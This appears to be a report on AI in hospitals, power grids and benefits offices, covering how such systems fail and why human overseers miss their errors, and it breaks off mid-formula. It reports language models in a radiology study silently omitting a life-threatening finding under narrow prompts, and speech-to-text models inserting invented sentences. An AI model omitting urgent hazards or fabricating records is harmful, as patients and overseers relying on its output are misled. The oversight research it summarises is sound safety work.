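# AI in critical infrastructure and public services: how it fails, why human overseers miss the errors, and how to design and test for it

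## What do AI systems do in essential services, and how do they go wrong?

US law defines critical infrastructure in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. As the nonprofit OpenMined summarises it, the definition covers physical and virtual assets whose loss would do significant damage to national security, economic stability, public health or safety. Examples include power, water, transport and hospitals. Benefits offices only partly fit this definition, but they belong in the same discussion because a wrong decision there can leave a household without money for food. As in many hospitals and control rooms, a machine also produces an answer and a person is responsible for catching its errors.

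Some of these AI systems are used in operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and signals. Mistakes in OT can have different consequences from mistakes in office computing. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the example that a failed model at a bank may cause an unneeded fraud alert, while a failed AI control system at a utility may cause a power cut or a loss of water.

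Other systems, called decision support, recommend, score or flag while a person formally decides. In automated decision-making, the system's output takes effect without a person's decision. If a clerk accepts every recommendation, decision support becomes automated decision-making in practice, even though the clerk still formally decides.

### Four examples

A hospital AI tool can search a head CT scan for fresh bleeding, highlight suspect regions and estimate the probability of haemorrhage. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Keeping an Eye on AI* to work out who does what. A radiologist or emergency doctor reviews the flags, reads the images and makes the decision, often under time pressure, and a senior radiologist may audit the results later.

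Driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steer, brake and accelerate without waiting for the driver, who watches the road and stays ready to take the wheel.

Operators in grid control rooms use SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software to read distant sensors and switch distant equipment. OpenMined lists AI dashboards that supplement SCADA and AI that manages load in real time, and HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* mentions detecting odd behaviour on the grid. In a simple case, forecasting software predicts the evening load, and the operator uses the forecast to decide how many power stations to run.

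Michigan's benefits offices use software called MiCARA, which combines AI with fixed rules to check cases in SNAP, the federal food-assistance programme, before approval. It flags possible errors, and an eligibility specialist makes the decision. According to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, MiCARA carried out 17,500 reviews in three months and found $150,000 in potential payment errors, or about nine dollars a review. An earlier Michigan program, MiDAS, wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud in its first two years. MiDAS was ordinary automation, not AI in the present sense, but the harm came from accusations sent with little or no human check, and a learned model can send those just as fast.

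### How far adoption has gone

The best figures on AI use come from medicine. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72 percent of physicians used at least one AI tool in their practice in early 2026, up from 48 percent in 2024. (The headline figure of 81 percent also counts doctors who were unsure which tools their practice offered.) Much of this use is reading and paperwork. Physicians were more likely to use AI to summarise research and standards of care (39 percent) than to help with diagnosis (17 percent). Vaidya's *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (2026) reported that by November more than half of US physicians told Doximity, which runs an online network for doctors, that they used AI daily.

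Hospitals adopted predictive AI, which classifies people or gives them a risk score, before the newer generative AI, which writes text. The federal health-technology office, ASTP (2025), found that 71 percent of hospitals had predictive AI in their electronic records system in 2024, up from 66 percent a year earlier. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* gave a 2024 share of 31.5 percent for generative AI. Both 2024 figures are two years old and probably too low now. ASTP's findings on evaluation may matter more for safety. Most hospitals evaluated their predictive models for accuracy and bias, but fewer did so for all or most of their models.

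The share of businesses using AI is lower when every business in the sector is counted, including two-person dental offices. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's chart of Census Bureau data, puts it at 27.6 percent for health care and social assistance in autumn 2026, slightly above the 24.6 percent for all American businesses.

Government use is growing from a low base. US federal agencies listed 3,611 AI uses for 2025, up from 1,757 the year before, though only 1,818 had reached a pilot or deployment, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Some of the rise may reflect changes in reporting. NASA's list alone grew by roughly 2,260 percent, to 425 uses, and a researcher who had analysed the inventory told FedScoop that better reporting probably explained part of the rest of the increase. Among the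 states, Nevada and West Virginia have bought software that scores food-assistance cases for likely errors, and Florida lawmakers have approved $4 million for something similar.

For power and water, the evidence of AI use is weaker. NIST, the US standards agency, predicted in its April 2026 *Concept Note* that infrastructure "will increasingly rely" on AI in office systems, operational technology (OT) and industrial control. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, wrote that industrial adoption was already outpacing security monitoring, though Lee runs a company that sells such monitoring. Government agencies took the prospect seriously enough to issue joint guidance on AI in OT in December 2025. None of these sources gives the percentage of control rooms that use AI.

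### Where the person stands

A human is "in the loop" if they approve each output before it takes effect, and "on the loop" if they watch while the machine acts and can step in. The radiologist and the eligibility specialist are in the loop, and the driver is on the loop.

Engineers have a finer scale. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up ten levels of automation in 1978, in a report on remote-controlled undersea vehicles. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens gave the list its best-known form in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). In paraphrase:

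1. The machine offers no help, and the person does everything.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for that.
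10. It decides and acts alone.

"In the loop" corresponds roughly to levels two to five, and "on the loop" to levels six and seven. From level eight upward, a person may still be responsible but has no reliable way to know what happened. The scale describes separate commands, so it doesn't fit some systems well, such as a steering system that makes many small corrections a second.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also saw that one number per system was too coarse. They split the work into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and allowed each its own level of automation. The head-CT tool shows why this helps. It automates much of the analysis, reducing a stack of images to one probability and a few highlighted regions, but it looks only modestly automated because it takes no action on the patient. A hurried doctor who works mainly from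 the score still makes the decision, but with evidence the tool has already filtered.

### What the person is there to do

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity that reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish three aims, each more demanding than the one before.

Handover means that a person takes over when the machine fails or reaches the limit of its competence. That person must know what is going on at that moment and still be able to do the job unaided. Deskilling is the loss of that ability after long reliance on automation.

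Error detection means spotting bad outputs and deciding whether to override them. Its natural measure is the catch rate, the share of the machine's wrong outputs that the reviewer detects and corrects.

Synergy is the most demanding standard, because the person and the machine together must outperform either one alone. The person has to override the machine when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right. Synergy therefore depends on false overrides, which are human changes that turn a correct output into a wrong decision, as well as on caught errors. Suppose a machine gets 50 cases in 1,000 wrong. A reviewer corrects 30 of them, a catch rate of 60 percent, but also spoils 40 that were right. The residual error, meaning the share of final decisions still wrong after review, is then 60 in 1,000, which is worse than the machine's 50 in 1,000 without review.

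Organisations often don't state the aim of human oversight, so nobody can tell whether it works. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. In some dangerous industries, operators must make that aim explicit in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

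Researchers also distinguish two ways the human overseer can fail. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than the risk warrants, usually because it has been reliable, as when a radiologist barely glances at scans that an AI tool has cleared. Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than other available evidence supports, as when a radiologist examines a scan properly, sees something suspicious and defers to the tool anyway. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside because both may lead to the same entry on the patient's chart.

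The resulting mistakes come in two forms. An error of commission is following wrong machine advice, such as treating a bleed that isn't there. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no warning. Careful people make both partly because of attention, habit and workload, and partly because the machine itself fails, sometimes in ways that are hard to notice.

### Failures the operator can see

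Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a search for cues that something may be wrong. A cue might be an output that breaks a known rule of the field, a low confidence estimate, a mismatch with an outside benchmark, or a sign that current conditions differ from those in the training data. The overseer has to receive the cue in time, notice it, and interpret it correctly. Machine failures vary widely in how many cues they produce. The extreme case is a silent failure, which gives the operator no sign that anything is wrong.

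A complete breakdown is the easiest failure to notice. When a server loses power or a program crashes, the screen goes blank, and the only difficulty is the handover that follows. But some breakdowns can go unnoticed. If a sensor feed freezes while the display keeps showing the last reading, the operator sees a plausible number, and only the old timestamp shows that something is wrong.

Anyone who checks a false alarm can see that it is false. False alarms arise because a detector needs a threshold, and one low enough to catch nearly every real case also flags many that merely resemble one. The rarer the real cases are, the larger the share of alarms that are false. Suppose a tool catches 95 percent of bleeds and wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy scans, and one scan in a hundred shows a bleed. In 10,000 scans it flags 95 real bleeds and 495 healthy scans, so about five alarms in six are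 false. The harm comes later, when a real alarm looks just like the false ones. Nobody outside the state government can calculate the share of false alarms for MiCARA, because Michigan has not disclosed how often the software flags a case wrongly.

When inputs fall outside the training range, the operator has a different kind of cue, because the situation itself looks strange. AI systems cope well with uncertainty that resembles their past data. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues that they struggle with cascading failures and crises that exceed their training assumptions, and proposes limits on how far such systems may act alone. For example, a demand forecasting model might be trained on ten years of ordinary weather. If a storm then brings down three transmission lines in an hour, the software still returns a number in the usual format. The operator knows about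 the storm but may not know whether the training data included one like it.

### Wrong answers that look like right ones

A confident wrong output looks the same as a correct one. A classifier picks the answer that best fits the patterns it learned, and the score beside it reflects that fit. The score can't be read as the chance of being right unless someone has checked the scores against outcomes. On a CT scan, a harmless calcium deposit can look as bright as fresh blood, and the tool may report a high probability of haemorrhage. Lane-keeping software may follow old road markings through a construction zone while the dashboard shows a steady lane. The evidence of the error is in the scan or on the road, so a person who looks only at the output will miss it.

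Language models can add fabricated text. They produce likely continuations, and that process does not by itself check the text against the record. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) tested 2023 versions of OpenAI's speech-to-text system and found that about 1 percent of transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Newer systems may well do better. Still, 28 percent of physicians in the American Medical Association survey used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, and an invented "patient denies chest pain" reads like a real one. A reviewer could catch the error by checking the recording, if the clinic keeps it.

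Two other failures are nearly invisible in any single case. One is drift, the loss of accuracy when the world changes from what the system was trained on. A hospital buys a new scanner, or rooftop solar panels change the midday demand for power, and the model keeps applying the old pattern. Sometimes the change is abrupt enough to notice. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alarm in April 2020, after the pandemic changed its mix of patients and the tool began to raise spurious alerts. Slow drift is harder to notice because a radiologist sees one scan at a time, and no single scan shows that accuracy has slipped from 94 to 88 percent. For this reason, Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers or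 safety officers track overall results over days and weeks and can order retraining. A third layer, compliance oversight, enforces laws and contracts.

A model can predict its target accurately and still do harm if the target is badly chosen. Designers often cannot measure what they care about, so they train the system to predict a proxy. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined software that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Spending had been lower for Black patients than for white patients with the same illnesses, so the software ranked Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. No doctor could have seen the bias in one patient's score, which predicted costs quite accurately.

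A similar problem could now arise in food assistance. Under a new federal law, most states with payment error rates of 6 percent or more will eventually have to pay part of the benefits themselves, and the national rate was 10.62 percent in fiscal 2025. But the main rate leaves out eligible people whom a state wrongly turns away, as a finance commentator pointed out to Blake. A tool tuned to that rate could improve the state's figures while eligible families go without benefits. Nobody has shown that MiCARA or its rivals do this, but the specialist using the tool would have difficulty telling if it did.

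### Missing output

When an AI system leaves something out, the person overseeing it has nothing to inspect. Sometimes the signal fell just short of the threshold, and sometimes the designers never gave the system a way to report it. A bleed detector, for example, can't report a skull fracture. Evidence from 2026 suggests that general-purpose models often leave things out too, even though they could in principle report anything.

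*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested four models on 64 short radiology scenarios written from templates. Each scenario described a lung nodule and a far more urgent finding, such as a tension pneumothorax (a collapsed lung under pressure, which can kill within minutes). Each model received every scenario under three instructions: report all clinically significant findings, work up the nodule in detail, or report only the nodule and mention nothing else. Two language models judged whether each answer mentioned the emergency.

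All four models reported the emergency nearly every time when asked an open question. When asked for a nodule work-up, GPT-4o reported it in 8 percent of scenarios, GPT-4o-mini in 9 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53 percent. Under the strict instruction, no model reported it. The work-up results are more worrying because a busy doctor might type that request and it forbids nothing, whereas the strict instruction explicitly told the models to keep quiet. The answers also looked competent. In roughly 70 to 75 percent of scenarios, the two OpenAI models completed the requested work-up and left out the emergency.

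Larger models and reasoning models did not reliably do better. On a subset of 24 scenarios, GPT-5 never mentioned the emergency under either narrow instruction, though only 9 scenarios gave usable pairs of answers for the work-up request and 21 for the strict one. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it at most 9 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it 83 to 96 percent of the time, and continued to even when Shin told it that doing so would count as failure. The breadth of the answer seemed to matter more than the difficulty of the task. When asked a single question about the nodule, models almost never mentioned the emergency, and their replies averaged about 189 characters, compared with 1,770 for the open request. With three questions, replies were longer and Haiku's rate of mentioning the emergency recovered to 88 percent, but the OpenAI models' rate stayed at zero.

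The results were similar for images. Shin pasted a yellow star or a faint disc onto chest images and asked the models to count ribs. The two OpenAI models never mentioned either object, and the Anthropic models mentioned the star about half the time. In an earlier experiment that Shin cites, 83 percent of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules also failed to report an image of a gorilla inserted into it.

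The study has a single author and relies on AI judges, artificial scenarios and models that newer ones have since replaced, so its percentages are a poor guide to how any product now in a hospital performs. It is still good evidence that the failure exists and that ordinary wording can trigger it, because each model served as its own control on the same input, and Shin counted an omission only where the model had reported the hazard when asked openly.

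Shin also tested a remedy in which a second model received the original description and the first model's narrow report, with instructions to flag any critical finding the report left out. On 24 scenarios where GPT-4o-mini had reported nothing, the second model caught every omission. On 24 matched scenarios with no hidden emergency, it raised three false alerts, none of which invented an acute finding. If that rate held in a clinic where one case in a hundred hides an emergency, staff would see about twelve false alerts for each real one. The remedy is probably still worthwhile because staff can see and dismiss a false alert, whereas an omission may go unnoticed, but someone has to read the alerts.

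### One fault in many places

The second model in that test came from a different company than the first, but the open instruction probably explains most of the result for this failure, since the same models reported nearly everything when asked openly. For most other errors, independence between models matters a good deal, and it is hard to get when many organisations buy from the same few suppliers.

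When many organisations share a supplier, one fault can affect them all at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres on the same day. The update was ordinary software, but AI carries a similar risk because many organisations reach a model through its developer's servers, where one change can alter the service for every customer. A crash is obvious, but a change that makes a triage model slightly worse at one kind of case is harder to notice. Each hospital sees normal-looking output, and comparing results with a neighbouring hospital that uses the same model doesn't reveal the error because both are affected.

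Pendleton and colleagues warned in 2024 about the concentration of essential systems in a handful of cloud companies, and they see several large outages since then as confirmation. They argue that AI makes the dependence circular, because the grid and communications networks increasingly need AI, which itself needs data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. A blackout could therefore take away the software that operators would use to recover from it. They also expect AI to gradually displace human labour, leaving fewer chances for anyone to intervene in real time or reverse course. They want operators and governments to build in resilience now, while changing the design is still affordable.

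## Why do people stop checking a machine that is usually right?

Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, described the basic problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate a process partly because they think people are unreliable. They then leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't automate and add two new ones, watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people are bad at watching and, without practice, soon become bad at taking over.

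An alarm only moves the problem, because someone then has to notice when the alarm stops working. Operators also can't verify each decision as it happens if designers chose the computer because it weighs more information than a person can, and does so faster. They can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. When a system rarely fails, its operators rarely practise handling failures, so the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training.

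Bainbridge was writing about ordinary process control, but the argument also applies to AI because it depends on how work is divided between people and machines. A doctor who reviews an AI tool's output is left with much the same job as a plant operator. Checking may be harder now, because a doctor can't read a neural network's rules the way an engineer could read the old controller's.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

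During the Second World War, Norman Mackworth investigated why British radar operators missed faint echoes late in a watch. He built a blank clock face with a pointer that moved one step a second and occasionally jumped two. Servicemen watched it for two hours and pressed a key when they saw a double jump. They missed roughly one jump in six during the first half hour and about one in four after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

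Experience reduces the decline but does not prevent it. The University of Chichester reports that in Sharpe's research with lifeguards, detection fell markedly after 10 to 30 minutes of watching, even though experienced lifeguards did better than novices overall. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (Sharpe, 2025) argues that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for humans. Even without that stronger claim, the decline is a problem for human oversight because many monitoring shifts last for hours.

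People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even over short periods. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. When tools were rare, the volunteers learned to stop searching sooner because a quick "no" was nearly always right.

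Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff objected in 2007 that many of these misses were hasty key presses, because the misses largely disappeared when volunteers could correct their last answer. That can't be the whole explanation. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped breast X-rays with known cancers into a clinic's normal workload, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30 percent of them. When radiologists read the same X-rays in a set where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12 percent.

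None of these experiments asked people to check a machine's answers. But if an AI tool is wrong in one case in a hundred, its errors are rare targets for the reviewer, and they become rarer as the tool improves.

### The complacency experiment

Unlike Mackworth's servicemen, most overseers have other work to do while they monitor. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), the best-known experiment on automation complacency, tested 40 people in this position on a simple flight simulator. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described the design in detail, with results from 24 adults.

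Each participant had three tasks on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, and watched four gauges for faults. A computer did most of the gauge monitoring. Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, a pointer drifted from its normal position. Usually the computer detected the fault, showed a red light and fixed it within four seconds. When the computer missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

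The researchers told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel. They also warned participants that the computer was not completely reliable and told them to catch whatever it missed.

For half the participants, the computer's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block (87.5 percent) for some of them and 9 of 16 (56.25 percent) for the rest. For the other half, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. According to a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, participants caught an average of 82 percent of the faults the computer missed when its reliability varied and 33 percent when it was constant.

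The gap was not statistically significant in the first ten minutes, but it was in every later block. At the end, the researchers switched off the computer's fault detection for 20 minutes. People used to constant reliability improved but did not catch up with the others. People with the 56 percent computer did not catch a larger share of its misses than people with the 87.5 percent computer, so within this range, steadiness seems to have mattered more than accuracy.

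In a second experiment, people had only the gauges to monitor, and they caught the faults the computer missed very efficiently, however reliable it was. They could evidently see the faults, so the competing tasks must explain most of the ones people missed in the first experiment.

This study tested volunteers using ordinary automation on a desktop computer. Its lesson about divided attention probably applies to AI too, and the problem may be worse with AI because many of its errors, unlike a drifting pointer, can't be seen just by looking.

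### Silence and bad advice

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computer aid that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The participants were 80 student volunteers, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The aid was very reliable but not perfect. The instruments were always right, and both groups could see them.

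Students with the aid made far more errors of omission. They responded to 59 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it responded to 97 percent of the same events. Students with the aid also made errors of commission, following its recommendations about 65 percent of the time when the instruments contradicted it.

Professional pilots also made both kinds of error. Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) put airline pilots in a simulator and gave them a false engine-fire message that the other instruments did not support. Every pilot who dealt with the message shut the engine down, although they said in interviews that a message alone would not be enough. Shutting down an engine that might be on fire is a cautious choice if the other engine works, so this result is less damning than it sounds. Afterwards, many pilots remembered supporting signs that the simulator had never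 shown. Staff who are asked whether they checked may therefore give a sincere but wrong answer.

In a later study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events the aid failed to report and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions but didn't reduce the number of events they missed.

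### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey argued in their 2010 review that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on how people divide their attention. A busy person shifts attention from the task the machine seems to be handling to tasks that nobody else will do. Usually nothing bad happens, so the person learns that checking less is safe and checks even less. Parasuraman and Manzey called this learned carelessness. A failure can interrupt this cycle only if the person notices it.

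People's attention can also shift while their eyes stay on the screen. Parasuraman and Manzey described experiments in which some participants opened all the data that contradicted the machine's diagnosis and followed the diagnosis anyway. Some of them may have looked at the data without taking it in, which attention explains well. Others may have understood the data and decided that the machine was more likely to be right, and explaining that decision requires a theory of trust. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* treats the difference between the two groups as morally important.

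The review also found these effects in both experts and beginners, and simple practice did not remove them. This suggests that an organisation is unlikely to solve the problem by telling people to pay attention.

### Is it wrong to look rarely?

Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, thought many researchers had used the word "complacency" too freely. People can't watch everything at once, so it is sensible to look less often at something that rarely goes wrong. Even someone who looks at the best possible rate will miss a fault that comes and goes between glances, so a missed fault alone doesn't prove that anyone was careless.

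In the 1993 experiment, each fault lasted ten seconds. If a person glances at the gauges every *T* seconds, with *T* at least ten, and recognises every fault they see, they have a 10/*T* chance of catching each fault. A glance every 30 seconds catches 33 percent of faults, and one every 12 seconds catches 83 percent. Those figures almost match the two groups' averages, so the groups could have been equally careful each time they looked and differed only in how often they looked.

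Whether 30 seconds is too long depends on whether looking sooner would do more good than harm. Let *p* be the chance that a glance finds a fault the computer has missed, *C* the harm from missing that fault, and *c* the harm from looking away from the other tasks. A glance is worthwhile when *p* × *C* is greater than *c*. The 87.5 percent computer missed two faults of ten seconds each, which were on screen for at most 20 of the 600 seconds, so *p* was about 3 percent. The 56 percent computer missed seven, so *p* was about 12 percent. The 1992 report gives no values for *C* or *c*, but people were told to focus on the other tasks, which suggested that *c* was high. The catch rates alone therefore don't show that these people looked too seldom.

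Moray's objection doesn't invalidate the experiment. A glance was worth several times more to people with the less reliable computer, yet they caught no larger a share of its misses. That looks more like habit than calculation, unless a glance was worth the effort for both groups, in which case both should have looked often.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* gives mixed evidence that people monitor reliable automation poorly because they grow complacent. Its model assigns a penalty to each pattern of looking, and the best pattern was the same however reliable the computer was. When the researchers applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than the others. But those people became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency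 should have made them less efficient.

Alberdi and colleagues (2009) also worry that the term "over-reliance" suggests a fault in the operator's attitude and so leads managers to respond with training or new procedures, which don't address all of the causes.

To tell complacency from sensible sampling, researchers have to record how often people look, either with an eye tracker or by making them click to reveal each reading. They also have to state the failure rate and the drawbacks of checking and of missing a fault, tell participants about them, and work out the best rate of looking. People are complacent if they look less often than that. A group that does the same task without the machine shows how many faults people would have caught anyway. Asking participants what they saw can help to separate failing to look at a reading from looking at it and discounting it.

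Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey (2008) came close to this standard. They used a simulated life-support system, where they knew exactly which readings a person needed to verify each diagnosis, and counted the readings participants opened. Participants generally opened too few, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis had tended to check least. So complacency in the strict sense exists, but most studies that use the word have not measured it.

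### Losing the picture and losing the skill

People who rarely check a machine also have more trouble when they have to take over from it. Mica Endsley defined situation awareness as perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. Someone doing a task by hand keeps this awareness up to date as they work, while someone watching a machine has to rebuild it when they take over.

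Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task in which an automated adviser failed partway through. After the failure, people who had used more automation took longer to decide. They had noticed the basic facts about as well as the others but understood them less well. A slow loss of reliability is harder to detect because, as Tan and colleagues point out, operators must infer it from a few partly random errors while they carry on with the task.

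Deskilling happens over months and years. In Bainbridge's theory, it affects both physical and mental skills. A practised operator makes a few smooth adjustments, while one who is out of practice overcorrects and then has to correct again. Operators also recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

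If the theory is right, the loss of skill stays hidden for as long as the machine works. It also weakens ordinary checking, because a person who can no longer do the task has less to compare the machine's answer with. Some of the most direct evidence on how quickly this happens with AI comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies.

### When people ignore the machine

People can also trust a machine too little. Operators sometimes ignore or switch off a system that would have helped them, which researchers call disuse. False alarms are a common cause. James Bliss and colleagues found in 1995 that most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. In the previous section's bleed detector example, about one alarm in six was real. Staff who behaved like Bliss's participants, and had no other way to tell the alarms apart, would ignore about five in six of the real bleeds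 it flagged.

Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley (2007) found that false alarms changed what people did both when the system sounded an alarm and when it was silent. Participants whose aid was prone to false alarms trusted its silence less, and their overall performance suffered more than that of participants whose aid tended to miss events.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of a person's, even when the machine is more accurate. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) asked people to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. People who had watched the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. But Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found that ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, so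 aversion is not the normal starting point. Experienced forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight, which made them less accurate.

These results fit with complacency if people's trust depends on the errors they notice. Obvious false alarms can make users distrust a tool that is still useful. If a tool fails silently, users can keep trusting it long after they should have stopped.

### What makes the effect larger or smaller

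Most of the classic experiments used ordinary automation, so their findings may not all apply to AI. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies published since 2015, with a total of 19,774 participants. They confirmed some of the older findings about trust and attention, and added factors such as professional expertise, knowledge of AI and the effort needed to check an answer. They also treated complacency and automation bias as the same thing, so their review can't answer Moray's question. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

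The largest single experiment in this report comes from *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure "according to the AI", and asked whether the figure was correct. They had written the "AI" figures themselves so that they could control the errors.

Participants caught some kinds of error far more often than others. They caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. In one table, the suggested figure was right but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the rules, and only 21 percent of participants accepted it. Participants spent no longer on wrong suggestions than on right ones. Lack of knowledge probably explains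 more of this pattern than lack of attention.

A rule that makes objecting harder can reduce the share of errors people catch without making their final decisions worse. Beck and colleagues required half their participants to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. This group rejected fewer figures and let more errors through, as expected if people avoid extra work. But they also rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent against 66 percent for the other group. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, accuracy was about the same in both groups.

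Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than demographic factors did. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but this is a correlation, and fewer than half the participants had completed the attitude survey. Three wrong suggestions at the start had no clear effect on later answers, though participants had to spot those errors themselves.

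A more basic limit of the experiment as a guide to oversight is that four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the results were wrong. Because people were reviewing a bad machine, the results are weak evidence of how they would behave after months with a good one.

Expertise usually reduces automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Among the nine that did, the effect was much weaker in those that combined experts with realistic tasks. Many of the others paid online workers to judge matters they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Their results may overstate the bias of a working radiologist, though they may be a good guide to how a tired clerk behaves.

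People who know a little about AI may be more likely to over-rely on it than people who know nothing about it. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reported a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI tended to be slightly averse to it, those with a little experience tended towards automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most.

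Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier public sample who were of similar age and had been to university. Participants saw an aircraft for a few seconds and decided whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

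In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. When the AI's advice was wrong, the adjusted chance of following it was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively as when it had not, but this made little difference in the young public sample.

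The difference between the cadets and the public may not be due to military training, because the groups also differed in other ways. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become familiar. The cadets also knew more about AI and were better at the task to begin with. In practice rounds they got 77 percent right, while the public got 52 percent, which is close to guessing. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and AI background but acknowledge that they can't prove training was the cause. The advice was also right only about half the time, and the design could not measure errors of omission, which are the main danger with a machine that is usually right.

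The same study reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure probably overstates aversion. Judging by the number of trials, the study seems to have counted every easy round with AI advice, including those in which the person already agreed with the AI and had no reason to switch.

Accountability has mixed effects. When Mosier and colleagues told some of their pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel that way. In the emissions experiment, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants did not improve accuracy either.

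In a study from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick held students accountable for different aspects of their work. Students who had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors, but those who had to justify their speed or their tracking did not. Reminding staff that they are responsible is therefore unlikely to make them check more carefully if their office judges them by how many cases they close.

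## How much error can a human check remove?

A reviewer who misses many errors can still be worth having, provided they catch some and don't spoil too many correct decisions. Three numbers determine whether they do more good than harm. Let *p* be the machine's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-override rate, meaning the share of the machine's correct outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. (The letters have different meanings here from those in the previous section.) A final decision is wrong if the machine erred and the reviewer missed it, or if the machine was right and the reviewer spoiled it:

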